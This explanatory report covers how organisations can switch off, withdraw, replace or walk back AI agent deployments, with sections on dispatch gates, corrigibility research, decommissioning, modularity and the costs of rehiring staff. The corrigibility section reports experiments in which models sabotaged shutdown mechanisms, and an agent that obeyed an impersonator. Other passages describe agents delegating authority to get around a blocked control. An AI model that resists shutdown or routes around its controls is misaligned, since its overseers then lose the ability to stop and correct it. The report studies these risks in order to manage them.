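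They suggest keeping a revocability record to help determine when a handoff is due. For each control, the record lists the intervention, the effects it blocks, the adaptations it allows for, the evidence that it works, the service it must preserve and the events that require a recheck. Any new communication relay or delegation of dispatch authority would require a recheck of the dispatch gate. Anyone proposing an update would have to state which controls it preserves, replaces or leaves without justification. A control can lose its justification while it still works. If the logs omit the fact that a dispatcher has passed its authority to another agent, the gate may still stop every vehicle, but the supervisor has no good grounds for believing that it does.

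Han and Boyle's paper is a research agenda, and they have run no experiments. They propose one in which researchers copy a group of agents, let the copies store and delegate different things, and then give each copy the same order to stop. They acknowledge that the gate is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass, but that knowing in advance is hard. The risk figure is also only as reliable as the list of adaptations behind it, which will be incomplete under deep uncertainty. Regular drills would help, because a supervisor who closes a quiet region for an hour every month might discover the stored routes without having predicted them.

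### A switch nobody can afford to use

Han and Boyle note that total shutdown meets any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero. That makes it a poor control for everyday faults. Suppose shutting down the delivery network costs £1 million a day, and the supervisor sees a 5% chance of a fault that would do £4 million of damage today. The expected damage is £200,000, so a supervisor who compares the costs will leave the network running. If the dispatch gate would prevent the same damage for £100,000 in lost deliveries, the supervisor would use it. Shutting down is worthwhile only when the chance of the fault exceeds 25%, and the damage may have started by the time the evidence is that strong.

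Being able to switch off the whole deployment is still worthwhile, because some faults would do far more harm than losing a day's deliveries. OpenAI called the ability to turn an agent off a crude but critical backstop. It also warned that people could lose that ability without a viable fallback, just as nobody can shut down the global banking system or the electric grid without causing very great harm. An organisation whose only control is total shutdown has a milder version of this problem.

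### Stopping on suspicion, restarting on evidence

Han and Boyle also propose that different parties hold the right to restrict a system and the right to restore it. A restriction that the organisation had authorised in advance for a specified risk would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards. Restoration would need new evidence and independent approval. In the shop, any clerk could suspend refunds, but only a finance manager who had seen evidence of a fix could turn them back on. The restarted agent could reuse knowledge that staff still trusted, but it could not reuse approvals from before the stop.

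They argue that stopping a system takes less evidence than restarting it. Events in June 2026 followed this pattern and showed the drawbacks it can have. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day. In Han and Boyle's terms, Anthropic had no feasible selective intervention, so it used the extreme one.

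Restoring access took much longer. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned for all users on July 1, which was 19 days after the order.

In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, which suggests that the case for stopping Fable 5 was weak. If so, customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks with little benefit. A low threshold for stopping a model is therefore easier to defend when the restriction is narrow and the review is quick. Perez observes that current legal provisions for stopping AI systems include almost nothing on how to resume operation.

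### Corrigibility, resilience and robustness

Much of the research on off switches is about corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, including being turned off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that an agent has a reason to allow shutdown if it knows it may be wrong about what is valuable, because a person's decision to press the switch then gives it useful information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a later result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has private information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of reward functions that guarantee corrigibility in a version of the same game.

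Reversibility is a property of the deployment and is distinct from corrigibility, which is a property of the agent. A perfectly corrigible claims agent would stop as soon as the insurer asked, but the insurer would then have nobody to sort the claims. Conversely, a shop could remove an agent that resisted, as long as the agent could not access the system that controls its passwords.

An agent that works against its controls makes every other safeguard less dependable. Perez cites experiments on 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. The set-ups were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic situations. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A deployment therefore needs to check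 who is giving a stop command.

Resilience, the ability to keep working or recover when something fails, can get in the way of a switch-off. In Han and Boyle's example, if the supervisor cuts a link to stop deliveries, a repair agent detects only a broken link and may replace it. Han and Boyle suggest letting repair agents propose repairs, while a supervisory process that the agents can't modify decides which ones to carry out. The insurer wants its claims service to be resilient, but it doesn't want repairs to restore access that it has taken away from its agent.

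A robust agent performs acceptably across a wide range of conditions, including unusual ones. A robust claims agent, for example, can handle smudged scans and obscure policies, so the insurer rarely has to switch it off. This is useful, but it gives staff little practice at working without the agent, so the insurer's most robust agent may be the hardest to remove.

### Taking an agent out for good

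Withdrawal permanently removes an agent from a process, along with its access, its data and the habits people have built around it. Casper and colleagues leave the safe retirement of agents to future research, so most advice comes from practitioners. The steps below draw mainly on interviews in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*.

1. Audit what the agent actually does. Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends comparing its last 60 days of activity with what the organisation assumes it does. An insurer should look back at least a year, because 60 days could miss the annual renewals.
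2. Map the dependencies, meaning the people, systems and other agents that use the agent's output or set it going. The labelling agent's map would include the payment system and the fraud report.
3. Plan the replacement, and warn the people whose work will change or increase.
4. Deactivate the agent and revoke its credentials. These include keys issued by outside services, access tokens, and settings that make one company's cloud trust logins from another's. Giving each agent its own key makes it possible to cut off one without disturbing the rest. Casper and colleagues add that someone must also terminate any subordinate agents and background tasks.
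5. Archive the configuration, including the prompts, reference articles and safety rules, so that staff can bring the agent back quickly if the replacement fails.

This order suits a planned withdrawal. If an agent is leaking customer data, the organisation should revoke its access first and map the dependencies afterwards.

Deactivating an agent does not remove it completely. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that after a company revokes a compromised agent's session, the agent's registration and trust relationships may remain as a dormant threat. Full removal deletes the identity from the company's central login system, which must then notify every connected organisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends tracking whether each agent is registered, active, suspended or retired, so that nobody confuses revoking an agent's access with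 deleting its records.

Suspending an agent is also a good way to test the dependency map. If the insurer suspends its labelling agent for a week and the fraud report comes out blank on Monday, the insurer has found a dependency that the audit missed and can still turn the agent back on.

Practitioners disagree about how much to keep. Bourgault wants the configuration archived, while Will Pocknell, director of cybersecurity at the technology firm Insight, describes cleaning up almost as if the agent had never existed. Both can have most of what they want if the organisation deletes every working credential, keeps the activity logs as evidence and stores the configuration without passwords. But the archive will lose value over time. If the insurer wants its agent back after the supplier has retired the underlying model, it will have to run the old prompts on a model it has never tested them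 with.

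## Composability and replaceable parts

Whether an archived agent will work with a new model depends on how tightly its parts fit one another.

A system is composable if its parts are joined through stable interfaces, so that each part can be added, removed or replaced separately. An interface is the agreed form in which two parts exchange information, such as the fixed format of a tool call. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces changes in others. If switching to a new model requires rewriting every prompt, the model and the prompts are tightly coupled, even if they are stored in separate files.

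### Weak links between parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) told a parable about two watchmakers whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unfinished subassembly. If each watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora finishes about nine in ten of the subassemblies he starts.

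Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. His shortcut undercounts the time Hora spends on completed subassemblies. The full calculation gives a figure closer to 2,000, which is still large enough to put Tempus out of business.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the links between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

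Short tests can miss dependencies that take effect slowly. Suspending the labelling agent for a week would reveal the blank fraud report, but it might not reveal that the fraud team has spent two years setting its staffing levels by the number of claims the agent marks as suspicious.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, offered a rule for where to divide software, a question Simon's theory leaves open. His example is a small indexing program that takes a list of titles and prints every rotation of each title in alphabetical order, so that a reader can find "Rules of Design" under D as well as R. The obvious way to divide the program follows the order of the work, with separate modules to read the titles, rotate them, sort the rotations and print them. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a decision that is likely to change. For example,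 only one module depends on how the computer stores the titles, and the others call it to get the characters they need.

Both versions work, and Parnas noted that the finished programs could even be identical. But they differ in how much work it takes to change them. Changing how the titles are stored means altering every module in the first version but only one in the second.

Under Parnas's rule, an insurer building an agent system would first list what is likely to change, which would surely include the model, and then keep everything that depends on the model in one place. Suppose the insurer instead divides the system by task, with one agent to read claims, one to label them, one to estimate costs and one to write letters. Each agent has a clear job, but if engineers have adjusted all four to the same model's behavior, replacing the model means reworking all four.

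*Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, combines the two approaches. It recommends single-purpose agents because they are easier to evaluate and replace than one large agent. It also recommends moving assumptions out of prompts and into explicit contracts, such as a fixed list of permitted labels. Small agents without such contracts could still be hard to replace.

Parnas also explained when a part can be removed. If the upper levels of a program use the lower ones but not the reverse, a programmer can cut off the upper levels and still have a useful product. The newsletter agent is at the top because it uses the customer list and nothing else uses the agent. The insurer's labelling agent also started at the top. It moved to the bottom when the payment system began to read its labels, even though nobody had changed its code.

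Parnas warned that a program whose modules hide design decisions would run less efficiently than the conventional version if programmers built it carelessly, because control would pass between modules so often. In an agent system, a handover between two agents may require another model call, which costs money and makes the customer wait.

### Modules as options

In *Design Rules, Volume 1*, Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark (2000) analyzed the value of replaceable parts and argued that the computer industry grew and innovated so quickly because it built complex products from subsystems that people could design independently. IBM's System/360 computers, introduced in the 1960s, are the classic example. Customers could upgrade the processor without rewriting their software, and other companies could sell compatible devices without IBM's permission.

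A toy example shows where the value comes from. A shop is considering two new tools for its complaints agent, one to look up orders and one to search the returns policy. Each is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 more or 10 less than the tool it replaces, independently of the other. The shop can try the new tools and keep the old ones if it prefers.

| Results of the trial | Chance | Value if the shop must replace both or neither | Value if it can replace each separately |
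|---|---|---|---|
| Both better | 1/4 | 20 | 20 |
| One better, one worse | 1/2 | 0 | 10 |
| Both worse | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 5 | 10 |

Installing both tools without the right to go back would be worth 0 on average. The right to reject the package is worth 5, and the right to reject each tool separately is worth another 5. The advantage of choosing separately grows with the number of tools. With 100 such tools, choosing all or nothing is worth about 40 on average, and choosing one by one is worth 500.

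The result depends on the components being independent. If the two tools always succeed or fail together, both kinds of choice are worth 10, and replacing the tools separately adds nothing. An agent's tools may well fail together when the model changes if an engineer wrote their instructions for the same model.

Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, approximate the value of a modular system as the sum of its modules' option values minus the cost of creating the modular architecture. A module's option value depends on how widely the results of new designs might vary, what it costs to experiment, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. Changing a hidden module doesn't affect decisions elsewhere, but a visible module is much harder to replace because it contains design rules that other modules must obey. In the insurer's system, the method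 for choosing a label can be hidden, but the list of possible labels is visible to everyone who uses them.

In the toy case, if trials are free, the shop should pay up to 5 for an architecture that lets it replace the tools separately. If each trial costs 3 and the package needs only one, separate replacement is worth 4 and the package is worth 2, so the shop should pay at most 2 for the architecture. The case for modularity is therefore weaker when testing is expensive, as it is when testing agents for rare failures.

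Separate parts can also make it much quicker to find a good combination. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500. An insurer whose agent has five layers, with four candidates for each, has 1,024 possible combinations. If the layers don't affect each other, it needs to test only the 20 candidates.

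These calculations are better for explaining why modularity has value than for measuring that value. In *Design rules*, Baldwin (2023) looked back and acknowledged gaps in the book that kept its tools and methods from being widely adopted. One difficulty is that a search tool has no record like the past prices analysts use to estimate a share's volatility. Under deep uncertainty, an insurer is unlikely to produce better estimates, but it can still ask which parts it would most want to replace and whether it could replace them.

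### An agent's layers

Most deployments have at least six layers that an organisation might want to replace. The examples below come from the insurer's labelling agent.

| Layer | A replacement the insurer might want | What makes it easier | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A cheaper or more accurate one | A shared format for sending requests to models | Prompts and checks adjusted to the old model |
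| Prompts | Clearer instructions for flood claims | Version numbers and a quick way back | The model's handling of other claims |
| Tools | A different policy database | A standard tool interface | Anything relying on the old tool's units, timing or error messages |
| Memory | A new store for notes on past claims | A documented data format | Notes that made sense only beside the old prompts |
| Permissions | Read-only access | Standard login and authorisation methods | Jobs that quietly relied on wider access |
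| Work process | Clerks checking a sample of labels | Written procedures and training | Habits, staffing levels and deadlines |

Standards have made the most progress on tools. The tool servers that Waghmare and Sufi sampled use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that also covers data and prompts. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports that MCP originated at Anthropic, which gave it in 2025 to a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people contributed to the protocol in its first two years.

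Without a common standard for connecting agents to tools, an organisation with five agent applications and 20 tools might need a separate connector for each pairing, or 100 in all. With a standard, each application and each tool has to support it only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

The version of MCP released in July 2026 also reduced a hidden dependence between applications and servers. Previously, an application could be tied to one running copy of a server because that copy held the record of their session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-completed claim form, it can issue a reference number that the model passes back with the next call. An engineer can then see from the call itself that it depends on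 an earlier one.

The same release shows that a standard interface can itself change. The Model Context Protocol notes on the release candidate describe breaking changes, which can stop existing connections from working. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reports that advertising technology companies had to rebuild their agent servers. The new version came with a formal policy for retiring old features, which should make later changes less disruptive, but an organisation that connects everything through one standard still depends on whoever maintains it.

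Permissions are at an earlier stage. The July release brought MCP's authorisation closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for granting access and proving identity. A month later, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) still listed agent identity and security for large organisations among the maintainers' priorities. It also listed messaging between agents.

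Even for tools, MCP standardises the form of a call more than its meaning. Two payment companies might both offer a refund function through MCP, but one takes the amount in pounds and the other in pence. A shop that switched from the first to the second without changing anything else could refund 60p instead of £60, and a shop that switched the other way could refund £6,000. One company might also pay refunds immediately while the other waits until midnight, which would matter to a shop that wants to be able to cancel them.

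### When a better model makes a worse system

The parts around a model have often been adapted to its behavior, so the model can be harder to replace than it looks, even though an engineer may need to change only its name in a settings file. Suppose the insurer's engineers noticed that their model tended to write "unclear" when it was about to make a mistake, so they built a check that sends those claims to a clerk. A new model might make fewer mistakes but flag uncertain claims differently, or not at all, so the check could miss them.

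In an invented example, the old model mislabels 4% of claims and the check catches 90% of those errors, so 0.4% of claims get through with a wrong label. The new model mislabels 2%, but the check catches only half of its errors, so 1% get through. In a department that handles 50,000 claims a month, switching to the new model would raise undetected errors from 200 to 500 a month. Both a supplier's benchmark and the insurer's own test of the model without the check would show an improvement.

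The remedy is to test the replacement inside the whole deployment, using old claims whose correct labels the insurer knows. AWS recommends versioning prompts, tool lists, model choices and policies, testing them, releasing them gradually and rolling them back if necessary. If the insurer records the model, prompt and check as one tested combination, it can return to that combination when a swap goes wrong. This gives up some composability, because the three parts now change together, but it better reflects how they depend on each other.

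Customers do not always decide when one model replaces another. For example, when Anthropic routes a flagged request from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8, a check that an engineer tuned for Fable 5.2 may not suit Opus 4.8's reply.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

An organisation might do better to wait if parts of an early deployment will be hard to replace. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investor in AI and business software, and may hold related investments. The paper is purely theoretical, so readers can check its argument without private data.

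The model has two dates. The best AI available today has usefulness *m*₀, and at the second date the best available has usefulness *M*, which nobody knows in advance. The firm has a level of skill *k*₀ at using AI, and the use itself has an importance *A*. One period of use earns *A* × skill × usefulness. A full deployment costs *I*, which the firm can't get back, and *δ* is the discount on later earnings. The firm has three choices:

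- **Deploy now.** The firm pays *I* and starts earning, and using the system adds *d* to its skill. At the second date its system captures only a share *ρ* of any progress, so its usefulness is *m*₀ + *ρ*(*M* − *m*₀). The value is *Ak*₀*m*₀ − *I* + *δA*(*k*₀ + *d*)[*m*₀ + *ρ*(E[*M*] − *m*₀)], where E means the average.
- **Wait.** The firm sees *M* first and then deploys only if that pays. The value is *δ*E[max(*Ak*₀*M* − *I*, 0)].
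- **Run a pilot.** The firm spends *p* now, earns nothing from it, and adds *ℓ* to its skill before making the same later choice. The value is −*p* + *δ*E[max(*A*(*k*₀ + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)].

Tewari measures modularity by *ρ*, the share of outside progress that an installed system benefits from without a new implementation. It ranges from 0, where the system stays as useful as it is today, to 1, where it benefits from all of that progress.

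For example, let *A*, *k*₀, *m*₀ and *δ* all equal 1. Future usefulness is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Deployment costs 1.5, and the firm learns nothing from it. A pilot costs 0.2 and adds 0.5 to the firm's skill.

| Choice | First date | Second date, if usefulness is 1 | Second date, if usefulness is 3 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 (does not deploy) | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.75 |
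| Pilot | −0.2 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 | 1.3 |
| Deploy | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 | 1 + 2*ρ* | 0.5 + *ρ* |

Deployment therefore beats waiting if the system captures more than 25% of future progress, and beats the pilot if it captures more than 80%. A tightly integrated system that captures 40% would be better than doing nothing this year but clearly worse than the pilot.

Faster progress can make immediate deployment less attractive. If future usefulness is 2 or 4 instead, waiting is worth 1.5, the pilot 2.8 and deployment 0.5 + 2*ρ*. Even a perfectly modular deployment is then worth 2.5, less than the pilot. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. Greater uncertainty also favours waiting or running a pilot, because a firm that does either can decline to deploy if the technology disappoints. If future usefulness is 0.5 or 3.5, with the same average as in the original example, the value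 of waiting rises to 1 and that of the pilot to about 1.68, while that of deployment stays at 0.5 + *ρ*.

The case for the pilot depends heavily on what the firm learns from each option. If the firm learned as much from full deployment as from the pilot, deployment would be worth 1 + 1.5*ρ* and would beat the pilot at any share above 20%. If nothing the firm learned from the pilot outlasted the current model, the pilot would be worth 0.55, less than waiting. Tewari suggests using pilots to answer questions that will still matter after the model changes, such as how to measure the quality of the work and which exceptions need human judgment.

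The model makes deployment less attractive by assuming that an early deployer can't rebuild its system at the second date, even when rebuilding would be worthwhile. In the example, if the deployer could spend another 1.5 to rebuild after usefulness reached 3, deployment with no modularity would be worth 0.75, the same as waiting. The 25% threshold would disappear, but the pilot would still be the best option below 80%.

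Tewari also leaves out the cost of modularity and says so. In the example, raising the captured share by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the value of deployment, so a firm choosing between modular and rigid deployment should pay no more than 0.1 for that increase.

An insurer could estimate its own share when the next model arrives. Suppose its installed system labels 80% of difficult claims correctly, only swapping in the new model raises this to 84%, and a small test system built from scratch around the new model reaches 90%. The installed system has captured four of the ten points of progress, so its share is 0.4. The share would be negative in the earlier case where a better model let more errors through, but Tewari's model excludes negative shares.

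### Safe parts, unsafe whole

A system can be dangerous even when each of its parts passes a safety test. Suppose one of the insurer's agents can read medical files but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can email customers but can't open medical files. Both pass their safety tests. If an engineer then lets the agents exchange messages so that emails can include more detail, together they can send one customer's diagnosis to another customer.

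Neither agent alone has all the permissions needed for the leak, so reviewing permissions agent by agent would miss it. The insurer would need to trace which information can reach each channel out of the system. The number of possible links makes this difficult. Ten agents that can all message one another form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190, not counting chains of three or more.

Checkpoints and duplicate detection are both sensible safeguards, but they failed in combination in the *ACRFence* experiments. Agents restored from a checkpoint repeated their requests, and duplicate detection missed the repeats. Separate tests of whether the checkpoint recovered accurately and whether duplicate detection caught exact repeats would have found nothing wrong with either.

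Small errors also add up. If ten agents handle a claim in turn and each independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, nearly 10% of claims will contain at least one mistake. A later agent may catch some of these mistakes, but it may also treat an earlier agent's guess as a fact. Agents that adapt can also find another way to produce an effect that a supervisor has blocked.

None of this is a reason to prefer one large agent. A single agent that can both read medical files and email customers could leak a diagnosis on its own. Using two agents at least lets the insurer control what passes between them, for example with a filter that allows a claim number and a payment amount but no free text. The filter protects customers only if every message between the agents has to pass through it.

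### Help and hindrance in going back

Composability can make it much easier to switch an agent off cleanly. Suppose the labelling agent receives a claim and returns one of twelve labels in a fixed format. The insurer could build a screen that lets a clerk do the same, and the payment system would accept the clerk's labels without changes. A person can stand in for the agent because the interface is narrow and designed around the work rather than the agent. The shop could likewise remove its agent's refund tool and keep the agent answering questions.

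The same convenience can make an agent harder to remove. When the insurer launches the labelling agent, two other systems might use its labels. If a new connection takes an afternoon to set up, 15 systems could be using them two years later, some connected by people who have since left. Even if each connection is easy to undo, the insurer has to find them all and give each system another source of labels.

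A central gateway can record every connection and refuse those without a named owner. It also reduces the number of links, since 20 agents need only 20 connections to the gateway. But every agent then depends on the gateway, which becomes a visible module in Clark and Baldwin's sense and may be the hardest part of the system to replace.

A deployment can be reversible or composable without being both. A shop that buys its newsletter agent as a single closed product can't replace any of its parts but can cancel it the same day. The insurer might be able to change its model in a day and still be unable to work without one. Tewari's measure of modularity would rate the insurer's system highly because it measures how well a deployment keeps up with progress and doesn't account for how hard it would be to stop using the deployment.

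Easy upgrades may even weaken the fallback, because each successful swap makes a full withdrawal seem less likely. The insurer could replace the model four times without trouble, then decide to stop using agents to label claims and find that nobody on staff has labelled one in five years.

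## Estimating the cost of walking back a deployment

The walk-back cost of an agent is everything an organisation loses or spends between deciding to withdraw it and restoring acceptable service. Most of this cost comes from rebuilding integrations, recovering data and records, renewing approvals, replacing lost skills and departed staff, helping users who relied on the agent, going without normal service, and rechecking the agent's past work.

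Organisations seldom publish what it costs to walk back a deployment, although the next section covers one public withdrawal, the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude. Many don't even know what their agents cost to run, which should be easier to find out because suppliers bill them for it. In a survey by the professional services firm KPMG (2026), a third of business leaders said limited understanding of usage costs was a key difficulty in deploying agents. The best evidence on walk-back costs therefore comes from related cases, such as doctors working without an AI tool they had got used to.

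The insurer's labelling agent shows how the costs add up. It has labelled 50,000 claims a month for two years, and 15 other systems use its labels. The 20 clerks who used to do the work have left the company or moved to other jobs there. All the insurer's figures are invented.

### Connections, records and approvals

To rebuild an integration, engineers have to find a system that uses the agent's output, give it another source and test the result. If this costs £40,000 for each of the 15 systems, the insurer pays £600,000. If clerks already have a screen for entering labels in the agent's format, the insurer might spend only £100,000 on testing.

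Customers can take some time to move even between two models from the same supplier. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations that depend on certain older models can keep using them for a limited period while they adapt. An insurer that moves work from an AI agent back to clerks has to change more than one that replaces a model.

The clerks will also need the information the agent has collected. Suppose it has notes on 3,000 open claims. If the notes are in plain English and take ten minutes each to read, the clerks will spend 500 hours catching up, which costs £15,000 at £30 an hour. If the supplier stores the notes in a form that people can't read, the clerks may have to ring the customers and ask them to explain their claims again.

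Approvals mostly add delay. If an auditor approved the claims process with the agent in it, going back to clerks may require a new approval, and each new clerk will need permission to open medical files. The paperwork may be cheap, but work can't start until it is complete. The insurer should therefore estimate the delay in weeks and include it when working out how long normal service will be unavailable.

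### Skills that fade and skills that never form

An organisation can lose a skill because experienced people stop practising it or because newcomers never learn it.

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the tool on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after.

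Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the tool, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the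 largest falls, which would be expected if their first period had been unusually good.

Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they first used it. That difference could be due to chance, or something may have reduced detection whether or not the tool was on.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of a similar tool. It measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they had the tool, did not rise while they used it, and was 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% after its removal.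 After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the before and after rates in either group.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors still used the tool on other days. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors had little to lose, since the tool hadn't measurably helped them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

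If the loss is temporary, the insurer might need to pay for only a few weeks of slower work and a refresher course. But the doctors in both countries still examined every patient themselves, while the insurer's former clerks haven't labelled a claim in two years, so the clerks may have forgotten more than either study suggests.

A trial published by Anthropic provides evidence that newcomers who use AI may never learn a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software developers two tasks using a programming library that was new to them. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. That group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

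According to Anthropic, the gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and may have learned from fixing them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four developers who had it do everything were the fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the trial can't show that asking only about concepts caused the higher scores. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it can't show what people will know after a year on the job.

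*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with logic puzzles: people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Because participants chose whether to ask, this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

This kind of loss is hard for the insurer to see, because a headcount would suggest that it still had a fallback team. It may have 20 people with "claims" in their job titles, all hired since the agent arrived and none able to recognise a wrong label.

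### Klarna and the price of rehiring

People often overstate what Klarna, a Swedish payments company, did when they say it replaced its customer service staff with AI and then had to hire them back.

In 2024 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Fortune, 2024). Finextra reports that the company's workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it didn't replace people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

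In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". But a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing people who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was testing a scheme in which people log in and work remotely, and hoped this would replace its few thousand outsourced human agents.

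Klarna therefore still had thousands of people answering customers when it changed course. It also kept the assistant. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports Klarna's estimate that, by early 2026, the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The case is good evidence that a company can cut too far and that keeping a human service makes it easier to adjust, but it gives no estimate of the cost of rebuilding a team from nothing.

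Surveys suggest that some employers have to rebuild. In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. International Business Times' *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* cautions against reading this as a third of all companies. Of the managers whose organisations had rehired, 40% cited knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace, and 38% had needed more human checking than they expected.

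Returning workers may also cost more. In a survey for SHL, which sells hiring tools, nearly half of US workers said they would want a significant pay rise to return to an employer that had laid them off, and 43% would want written guarantees of job security. Only 6.6% would refuse outright, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*. These answers may differ from what workers would accept in practice.

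The survey's main result is less useful because its meaning differs between news reports. According to People Matters, nearly a fifth of all the US workers surveyed had lost their jobs to AI and been asked back. The headline of *'AI rebounding'* (Joshua Hong, 2026) gives the share as a fifth of those whom AI had replaced, which would be far fewer people.

The pay rises are a small part of the insurer's costs. Suppose it needs 20 clerks, and each costs £15,000 to recruit and train, plus £20,000 in wages before they can work alone. That comes to £700,000. If half of the clerks insist on 15% more than a £30,000 salary, that adds only £45,000 a year.

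### Users who want the old system back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's features mattered to people, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports.

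*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the protest's hashtag. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and had built their working methods around its output. One, who ran a creative business, called losing the model without notice a huge blow. Walking back a deployment causes customers like this losses that the supplier doesn't bear.

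The posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so the percentages describe the protesters and not ChatGPT's users in general. Reactions also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found expressions of attachment in 78.4% of the Japanese posts it examined and 38.2% of the English ones.

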